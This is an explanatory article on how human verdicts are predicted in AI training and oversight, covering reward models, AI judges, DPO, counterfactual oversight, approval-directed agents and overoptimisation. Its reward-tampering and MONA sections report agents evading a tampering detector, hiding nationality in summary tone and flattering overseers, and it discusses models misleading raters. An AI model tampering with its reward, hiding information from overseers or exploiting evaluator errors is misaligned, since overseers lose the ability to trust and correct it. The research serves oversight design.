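# Predicted and actual human verdicts in the training and oversight of AI

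## What separates an expressed verdict from a predicted one

Companies that build chatbots and AI agents rely on human judgement at two points. During training, judgements about which outputs are good lead the model to produce more like them. Later, when an agent is about to delete a file or send a payment, someone has to approve or refuse the action. At both points, a person can look at the particular output or action and judge it, or a machine can estimate what that person would have said.

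An *expressed verdict* is a judgement that a person gave on a particular output or action, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a click on "approve". A *predicted verdict* is a machine's estimate of the judgement a person would give, which the developer uses instead of asking someone. Both can differ from the *considered verdict*, the judgement a person would reach with enough time, information and attention. For example, a hurried click on "approve" may be a poor guide to the considered verdict.

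Most methods in use descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. In RLHF, the reward derives from human choices. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs.

### One answer under four arrangements

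Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short program that counts the days between two dates. The chatbot's program is tidy and well commented, but it ignores leap years, so the count for any period that spans 29 February is one day too low.

In the simplest arrangement, a person rates the AI's output directly. Suppose a contractor has a few minutes to compare two programs that count the days between dates. The contractor tries 1 March to 10 March, gets nine days, and picks the tidy program. That choice is an expressed verdict because the contractor made it and no machine predicted any part of it. With an afternoon and a calendar, the contractor might have chosen differently, but nobody collected that more considered verdict.

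Developers train a *reward model* on human choices so that it scores new outputs as those people would. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number instead of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method became standard. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the developers got more training data from the same labeling work. The contractors expressed verdicts on the answers they ranked. If the reward model scores a leap-year program they never saw, its score is only a prediction of the verdict they would give.

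An *AI judge*, a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade outputs in place of a human rater, needs no training on ratings of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the judge receives the user's request, two answers labeled A and B, and a written principle, such as a question about whether the answer is truthful. Early versions compared the probabilities that the judge assigned to the letters A and B as its next word. Newer judges write out their reasoning before they choose. Preference labels or scores from an AI judge become *AI feedback* once a developer trains on them. The people who wrote the principles judged that truthful answers, for example, are better, but no person judged which of the two answers was better.

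Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write Z for the label a person gives a pair of answers and Ẑ for the label an AI judge gives the same pair. The judge is biased wherever its probability of preferring an answer differs from the person's. AI judges tend to overrate longer answers, answers in the first position and answers that resemble their own.

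In the last arrangement, the chatbot checks its own program. *Self-critique* is a model's evaluation of its own output against written principles or a rubric (a checklist of criteria, often written for a single request). Developers use the evaluation to revise the output or to score it. The verdict again comes from a machine applying rules that people supplied. A model that forgot about leap years when writing the program may well forget them when checking it, though a good checklist can help. Lambert reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, had its Composer 2.5 model review its own work during training with a list of common bugs in the prompt, and insert a hint where it found a bug.

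The same distinction applies to approving actions, where a permission classifier may stand in for the person who would otherwise click "approve". Two kinds of error matter in this and every other setting. A *wrong approval* is accepting a bad output or action, and a *wrong refusal* is rejecting or blocking an acceptable one. Researchers call a wrong approval a false positive when they are counting approvals, but a false negative when they are counting detected dangers.

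### What is good, what raters say and what training rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give names to three quantities that are easy to run together:

- **R\*** is whether the output is truly good, for example whether the program is correct. Researchers usually establish it with expert evaluators who have no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale.
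- **R-human** is what human raters say, typically individuals working against the clock.
- **R-train** is what training rewards, usually the score of a reward model that developers built from R-human because asking people every time would cost too much.

R\* and the considered verdict are close, and for many tasks a panel of unhurried experts is the best available measure of either. They can still differ, because careful people are sometimes wrong about whether a program works. For a poem or a joke, it is less clear that there is a correct answer apart from the considered verdict.

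Any two of these quantities can differ. The contractor who tested two dates in March approved a faulty program, so R-human was high and R\* was low. A sharper contractor might reject the program while the reward model still scores it highly, because it has learned that raters like comments and clean layout. R-train would then be higher than R-human. Even if R-train reproduces the raters' verdicts perfectly, it can differ from R\* because it also reproduces their mistakes. A reward model may average out the mistakes of individual raters, but it cannot average out a mistake that nearly all of them make.

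Wen and colleagues measured these distances in a programming task. In a pilot study, human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers built an R-train that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This crude proxy correlated with actual evaluators' verdicts at 0.59. One evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63, so the proxy predicted an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as a second evaluator would have. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who checked R-train against human raters would therefore have found little wrong with it, but would have learned less about whether the programs worked.

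InstructGPT's figures show how closely a reward model can match its raters in ordinary use. Its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who produced their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers whose data was not used in training 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These percentages describe answers from models of that period and do not show how well the prediction holds up once a policy starts producing different kinds of answers.

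### From choices to scores

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to put a consistent number on one. Reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every item a hidden score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

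Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the score. If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that 69% of raters prefer the first. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 give the same 69%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

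Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave one answer a 69% probability and the rater picks it, the penalty is 0.37. If the rater picks the other answer, the penalty is 1.17, and training changes the scores more.

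A score difference of 0.8 could mean that 31% of raters firmly prefer the second answer, or that every rater wavers and would choose it about three times in ten. The formula treats the two cases alike. It also implies that near-unanimous preferences must reflect a very large gap in score, although people occasionally press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which would lower the 69% in the example to about 67%.

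### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point π_ref. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since the start of training, averaged over the answers the policy now gives, and its unit is the nat. An answer that has become ten times more likely contributes 2.3 nats. With the coefficient β at 0.1, this subtracts 0.23 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer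 more than 0.23 points above the alternatives.

The penalty exists because the score is a prediction. People rated answers that resemble the starting model's, so the ratings constrain the reward model's output less as the policy moves away from those answers. *Overoptimisation* is training so hard against a predicted verdict that the predicted score rises while the real one falls. A larger β, the weight on the penalty, keeps the policy closer to the starting model but makes the gains smaller.

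Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already trains the policy on predicted verdicts. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm used the score to update the policy. People's verdicts entered that stage only through the reward model. Comparing RLHF with training on AI feedback therefore largely means comparing two ways of predicting verdicts.

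From early on, the design was meant to predict human verdicts. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human preferences, but judged that using people directly as the reward would be far too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they ran three processes at once. The agent acted to maximise its predicted reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour, and the researchers repeatedly refitted the reward predictor to all the comparisons collected so far. Across eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, and on Qbert the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback.

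The paper's abstract gives the share of the agent's interactions that received feedback as less than 1%, while Christiano and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives it as about 0.1%. The settings for the Atari games allow a rough check. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps in total, which is 0.55% of the 50 million steps the agent trained for. For the games, then, "under 1%" is right and 0.1% looks too low. On either figure, no person gave the reward for more than 99% of the agent's steps.

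The experiment also showed that predictions can become unreliable as the agent's behavior changes. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using computer-generated labels in place of people's, the agents sometimes learned only part of the task and behaved oddly. One Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The predictor had never received labels on the kind of play that the agent later developed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

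### Learning from the labels directly

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) seems to avoid relying on predicted verdicts. It trains the policy on pairs of answers that people have already compared, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which has become common because it is much simpler to run.

It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective has a known form: take the starting policy and multiply the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

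$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term comes from the rescaling and is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from another. The resulting formula for the probability of each human choice contains only the policy and its starting point, and a developer can train on it directly. With β at 0.1, the score difference of 0.8 from the earlier example means that the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other has grown by a factor of e⁸, about 3,000, from the starting point. Small changes per word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of perhaps hundreds of words.

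Every DPO update uses a label on the answers it trains on. If people supplied the labels, those are expressed verdicts, but developers often take them from an AI judge, in which case the labels are predicted too. Users receive new answers that nobody rated, and the policy has to generalise to them from the pairs it trained on. Lambert writes that DPO is at its core learning a reward model, and calls it a common misunderstanding that it trains only a policy. The original DPO paper left open how well this implicit reward model would generalise.

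In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models were usually less accurate at ranking answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers trace the weakness to wording. Raising an implicit model's score for one answer can leave its score for a differently worded answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, a DPO-trained Llama model averaged 55.4, against 68.0 for a dedicated reward model from the same Llama family. The two had different training data, so the method may account for only part of that gap. Razin and colleagues' controlled comparison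 is better evidence. It does not show that DPO is worse in general, but it does show that a DPO-trained model still predicts verdicts and makes its own characteristic errors.

### Source, freshness and cost

Cost explains much of the shift from asking people for their verdicts to predicting them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Judging a chatbot's answer takes longer than judging the two-second clips in that study. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from an AI judge costs less than one cent.

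Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but considerably biased. This holds if the aim is to learn what raters prefer. Measured against R\*, human labels are also biased, as would become clear the following February in the case of the contractor with the leap-year program.

| Arrangement | Source of the verdict | Freshness | Cost |
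|---|---|---|---|
| A person rates the output | Expressed, on this output | Current | About $1 to over $10 per label |
| A reward model scores it | Predicted from people's choices between other outputs | As old as the latest batch of labels | Human labels first, then computing only |
| DPO on human labels | Expressed on the training pairs; none on later outputs | Fixed once labelling stops | Human labels, but no separate reward model |
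| An AI judge compares it with another | Predicted, under principles that people wrote | Looks at the current output; principles and judge are older | Under $0.01 per label |
| The model criticises itself | Predicted, under principles or a rubric | Looks at the current output; rules and model are older | Computing for the extra text |

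## Theory: the case for predicting the overseer, and the objections

One reason to predict a verdict is to save money. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper on the 2017 Atari experiments, gave a more ambitious reason, which was that a machine that predicted its overseer well could bring human judgement to decisions too fast or too numerous for anyone to look at. His argument does not depend on any particular kind of AI, so we can examine its logic before asking how well real predictors perform.

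### A person in the counterfactual loop

Take a system that makes a million decisions a day, such as which assets to buy or which crate in a warehouse to move next. If a person spent five minutes on each, one day's decisions would take more than 83,000 hours. Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop" keeps a person on hand but hardly ever calls on them. Whenever the system needs a verdict, it goes through these steps:

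1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a tiny probability, say 0.001%.
2. On heads, it sends the case to a person, along with the background they need. The answer may come back long after the decision.
3. On tails, nobody sees the case.
4. Either way, and without knowing how the coin fell, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

If a system makes a million decisions a day and consults its overseer on 0.001% of them, it averages ten consultations a day. Ten people could each spend a whole morning on one case. The overseer could even be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a democracy, because no decision has to wait for the answer.

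Despite the word "counterfactual", the system makes an ordinary conditional prediction about what the person will say if the coin comes up heads. Ten times a day the person gives an answer, which can prove the prediction wrong.

Christiano gave two reasons for keeping those ten consultations. The first is that people who never judge cases forget how, although staying in practice takes few consultations. One person could do it by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. The second is that a weaker system needs many actual verdicts as training data, though similar machines can share them. A more capable system could infer a lot from other evidence. For example, if it has heard someone say "please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that they would object to a plan that drops the boxes.

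Christiano claimed that with a strong predictor, any failure is either the predictor's or one that would also have happened under human oversight. This is close to true by definition. If the system approves a bad action, either the person would have refused it, so the prediction was wrong, or the person would have approved it too. The division is still useful because a bad prediction calls for more or better labels, while a bad overseer needs more time, information or expertise. But it doesn't show how common either failure is. It also treats decisions one at a time, although someone who saw all million decisions might notice a pattern that nobody would find in ten.

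Christiano acknowledged that the scheme does not make a system more willing to accept oversight. A machine able to bypass its overseer could still do so under the scheme, and the predictor adds another part that can fail.

### Acting on predicted approval

An agent can choose all its actions by the same idea. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to produce the best outcome. At chess, a goal-directed agent plays the moves it expects to win, while an approval-directed agent plays the moves it expects its overseer to rate highly, so its play is limited by the overseer's judgement.

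Christiano accepted that loss in return for milder failures. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions after a glance, the agent behaves sloppily and someone notices. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from the people who would fix it. Christiano's approach also doesn't require anyone to settle the agent's goals in advance, since each new situation gets a new verdict.

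The overseer's rating scale affects which risks the agent takes. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent can drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the alternative is a long detour, and the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the agent takes the detour. A click on "approve" resembles the 0-or-1 scale, so a system that acts whenever approval is likely could take risks that the overseer would refuse if told the odds.

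A predicted verdict may also be better than a real one. The person available at the moment of decision may be rushed, tired or frightened. The person consulted about one of the day's ten cases can take hours, so a predictor trained on those answers has a target closer to the considered verdict. Christiano proposed testing this by recording the context of some decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding quickly better predicts the result. If the AI does, much of the objection to automating such decisions goes away.

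The argument works only if someone collects verdicts that people took time to reach, because a predictor trained on hurried verdicts will predict those instead. But more deliberation is not always better. Christiano worried that very long reflection might change a person's priorities in strange ways, and preferred to define approval as what someone would say after a few hours under normal conditions.

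### Why influencing the verdict pays

Everything so far assumes that verdicts reach the machine unaltered. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to maximise the answer. The assistant can raise its rating by being useful, but also by nudging the user towards simpler tastes or a habit of giving high marks, and the training signal is the same in each case. Researchers call it *reward tampering* when a system interferes with the process that produces its reward.

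Whether an agent gains from tampering depends on which evaluator judges the plan to tamper. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI agents, summarises results by Tom Everitt and others. An agent that judges possible futures by its present utility function, the formula by which it now scores outcomes, gains nothing by rewriting that formula, but an agent that cares about whatever reward it will receive later does. By the same reasoning, an agent has an incentive to modify human enforcement that keeps it from its goal.

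Uesato and colleagues reduce the problem to two actions. An agent can do its task, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the machine records. In ordinary training the agent gets a score for the action it has just taken, so it receives 1 for the task and 10 for the button, and learns to press the button.

*Decoupled approval* separates the action taken from the action judged. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training uses the score only to update the action it asked about. That gives four cases:

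| Action taken | Action asked about | True approval | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 1 | 1 |
| Task | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Task | 1 | 11 |
| Button | Button | 0 | 10 |

If the agent presses the button half the time, questions about the task score 6 on average and questions about the button score 5. If it presses the button nine times in ten, the averages are 10 and 9. The gap remains 1 point, the same as the gap between the true verdicts, because the button inflates both scores equally.

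The general proof follows the same route. In policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the update is the recorded score multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the action k that the agent asked about. Write δ for the true approval and c for the corruption:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

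The agent drew the two actions separately, so c is independent of k. Because the gradient term also averages to zero, the corruption does not affect the average update.

Uesato and colleagues also tried Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and found that independence was easily lost. As the agent's policy drifted during training, it often asked about the button in the same periods when it often pressed it, so high scores still coincided with questions about the button. The researchers corrected for this by giving rarer questions larger updates. Across 100 runs of the two-action problem, the estimates favoured the task more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% of runs with decoupling alone, and none without decoupling.

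The main experiment used a simulated 3D world in which agents collected apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
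| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because an approval-trained agent maximises only the approval of its next action and so had no reason to go looking for the blocks. It still threw them when they lay on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Using the detector was worse than having no detector, as the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

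The guarantee depends on the button inflating every score equally. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only when the overseer is asked to score the button, as when an action persuades the overseer that actions of its kind are excellent. An agent that presses with probability p then receives an average score of 10p for the button and 1 for the task, so training favours the button once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising, and suspect that decoupling still helps while they are rare. Persuading a person looks more like this case than like raising every score equally. Decoupling also makes the job harder for human overseers, who must judge an action without ever seeing its effects. Nobody had to do this in the experiment, because a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval.

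### Keeping the prediction away from the person

Consulting a person checks a prediction only if the person answers independently of it. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with the predictor in 80% of cases. If the screen shows the predicted verdict and the reviewer accepts it without looking further half the time, measured agreement rises to 90%, although the predictor is no better. Further training on the reviewer's verdicts then corrects fewer of the predictor's mistakes.

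The same problem arises for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If everybody trusts an oracle that forecasts a fall in a company's shares, the shares may fall because of the forecast. Training on the outcome then rewards self-fulfilling forecasts. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the usual remedy, the counterfactual oracle, is the same idea as Christiano's counterfactual oversight. The system withholds a random selection of answers from everyone until the true answer, or the person's verdict, is recorded, and it trains only on those cases. People see and use the other answers.

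Isolation removes the gain from influencing the label. Choosing the training cases by coin flip keeps them representative, because any case might be chosen and the system cannot predict which. It also makes isolation practical, since only ten answers a day have to stay hidden.

Applying this to the approval of actions takes care because, in Christiano's version, the system acts at once and the person may reply days later, when the action may already have changed what they see or want. A faithful check would show the person the situation before the action and hide the prediction. Uesato and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which the overseer scores a written proposal before the agent carries it out, but they call it impractical because every step has to wait for a person.

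Withholding predictions does not block all of their influence. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several firms each running a counterfactual oracle on the stock market. Each firm withholds its forecasts on its own randomly chosen days, but the other firms' forecasts still move prices on those days, so the oracles can learn manipulation from one another. Dai agreed only vaguely and asked for a clearer example. A similar worry applies to human reviewers. Someone who has read a model's work for years may have adopted some of its standards, and hiding one prediction will not undo that.

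### Approval that ignores outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", brought approval-direction to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it helps later. Any foresight the agent learns from training therefore comes from the overseer.

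The researchers proved how this changes an agent's incentives. They count an agent as having an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that brings reward three steps later. It still gains by making the overseer think well of the present action, so it still has an incentive to flatter the overseer within a single step.

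One of their experiments shows how easily the protection fails. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based only on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances less favorably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It did not do this under MONA. But when the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion of the summary with the result that a frozen copy of the model obtained from it, the model encoded nationality again.

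They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer and never on its outcome. This rule prevents the overseer from using outcomes to correct mistakes in judgment. In the earlier example, an overseer who waited until the date program gave a wrong count in a leap year would have caught the fault. But basing approval on outcomes would also let the agent earn approval through steps that the overseer does not understand.

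### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

All these designs protect the route by which a verdict reaches the machine, but they do not help if the evaluator is wrong about some actions. An agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will find both good actions and actions that fool the evaluator, and its objective does not favor the good ones.

Suppose an evaluator errs on one plan in 100,000, and gives that harmful plan a higher score than any honest plan can reach. An agent that considers ten plans has a 0.01% chance of encountering such a plan. An agent that considers a million will encounter about ten and almost certainly carry one out. The evaluator is 99.999% accurate on randomly chosen plans in both cases. Researchers have measured a common form of this problem, overoptimisation in reward models.

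Critics of approval-direction conclude that nobody should build an agent whose aim is a high evaluation. They compare a schoolchild who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever their mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child, unlike the first, gains from any trick that would fool her. Making the imagined mother wiser only makes those tricks harder to find.

Defenders answer that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot find its mistakes. An agent that compares single actions also searches far fewer options than one that compares whole plans. This helps with a robot that has ten possible moves, but it helps little with a language model, whose single action may be three paragraphs of text.

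The defenders' better reply is that somebody has to teach the first child to care about hard work, and may get it slightly wrong. A child who ends up caring about challenge instead may enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. The critics think small errors in an agent's values stay small, because the agent isn't searching for them. The defenders think an agent that has learned to value pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds will pursue pictures just as relentlessly. The dispute depends on whether errors in the agent's values or errors in the evaluator grow faster as the agent becomes more capable, and neither side has proved an answer. The critics' objection does at least establish that an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how it will perform when an agent searches for its errors.

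Random consultation offers a partial defence because it samples the actions that the agent chose. If the agent keeps exploiting a mistake, the exploit soon makes up much of what the overseers see. At a million decisions a day and a consultation rate of 0.001%, the first instance would reach a person after 2.4 hours on average, by which time the agent would have repeated it about 100,000 times. That may be tolerable for a badly worded email, but a single irreversible action has only a one in 100,000 chance of being sent to an overseer, and the answer may come too late.

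### Predicting someone who can be fooled

Even a perfect predictor of an overseer's verdicts will reproduce the errors the overseer makes about things it cannot see. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI that has learned to predict what a security camera will show. The AI predicts the same image whether a diamond stays in its vault or a thief takes it and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. Anyone who uses the predicted image to choose actions may therefore choose one that leads to the theft.

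An overseer's verdict can be wrong in the same way as the camera's image, as in the examples of the hurried contractor and the leap-year program. In some experiments, training taught models to mislead their raters, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

The natural reply is to improve the overseer by giving the people behind those ten daily consultations a calendar, test tools and an afternoon, then training the predictor on what they say. This should work for the leap-year bug, but it cannot work for an error that nobody finds even with that help. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor gives access only to what could have been observed and entered its training data. No label records what people would have said if they had known a fact that none of them discovered. A predictor can therefore learn to match the best-informed overseers consulted, but we can only guess whether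 it would generalise beyond them in the right direction.

Hubinger and colleagues still see a use for predictors. They suggest asking a predictor for things such as the work a careful researcher would produce, rather than choosing actions by whichever forecast looks best. This avoids searching for forecasts that look misleadingly good, but it gives up the purpose Christiano had in mind.

### The reassessment of 2026

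Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tried to separate approval-direction from the methods Christiano had proposed for building it. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, has people judge with the help of AI assistants, trains a new model to imitate the combined team, and repeats. Byrnes never expected IDA to produce very capable systems, but thought approval-direction, the older idea, might be viable without it.

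Byrnes, following the researcher Abram Demski, explains the appeal in terms of timing. An agent that wants a high rating from its overseer tomorrow has reason to brainwash the overseer tonight. Submitting its plans to today's overseer removes that reason, because today's overseer would be appalled by a plan to brainwash them. This applies to a person the same step that protects an agent's utility function.

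Demski had named two difficulties. The first is that no actual person can judge every plan the agent considers. Someone going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may differ from the original. The second is that the overseer may not be competent to judge a plan. If the agent considers "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up for the purpose, a copy of the overseer has no idea whether that is wise. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limit for MONA, which would have had trouble learning AlphaGo's move 37, a winning move in Go that top players at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

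Byrnes adds an example from human life. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise but does not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex honest, because as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, Alex imagines Hugh condemning it. So in people, imagined approval can sometimes restrain the pursuit of real approval. Byrnes does not know whether this leads to a way of building safe AI.

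One reader replied that people working on hard problems seem to want the approval of actual colleagues, and that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it when it departs from what is good. Byrnes answered that the example only had to show that a mind can work this way. That is fair, but the Alex story still leaves out the feedback loop that Christiano's coin provided. Without that loop, the imagined overseer can drift unnoticed.

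Another reader suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its plans until the simulated person understands them, so that the person could trace unfamiliar physics back to familiar ideas. This might ease the competence problem, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its action before the verdict can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation earns the same approval as a correct one.

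### From incentives to actual models

The proofs about tampering describe what training rewards, not what a trained model ends up trying to do. In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the machine computing an oracle's score is a physical object that the oracle might hack. Christiano replied that the usual training methods would not push it to do so. Dai then pointed out that one model might try to match the person's answer while another tried to lower the number in the grading computer. The two behave identically whenever no hacking occurs in training, so training cannot distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive but guarantees nothing about behaviour, since a model might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

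Theory also cannot supply the numbers the case depends on, such as how often a predictor is wrong and how much worse it gets as the policy moves away from the cases people have judged. Consulting people ten times a day produces 300 verdicts in a month. If the predictor matched all 300, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%. At a million decisions a day, that would still allow up to 10,000 wrong predictions daily.

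## Statistical results: how many human verdicts a predictor needs

An agent may search for a predictor's mistakes, so a developer needs to know more than the predictor's accuracy. It would help to know how far a policy can move before the predicted score loses its meaning, given the number of human labels used to train the predictor, and how many new human labels it takes to correct a large batch of predicted ones. Researchers have formulas for both, although most of the supporting experiments use a large model in place of human raters.

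### The rise and fall of the real score

Measuring overoptimisation with people takes a lot of labour, because they have to rate the policy's new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated a reward model's scores as the true ones. They used this "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

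They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the answers away from what the policy would usually give, by log n − (n−1)/n nats. This is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

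$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at the start, and β how quickly the improvement diminishes. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. For example, suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 0.66, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores.

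Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment at n = 60,000, and the formula fit those results too.

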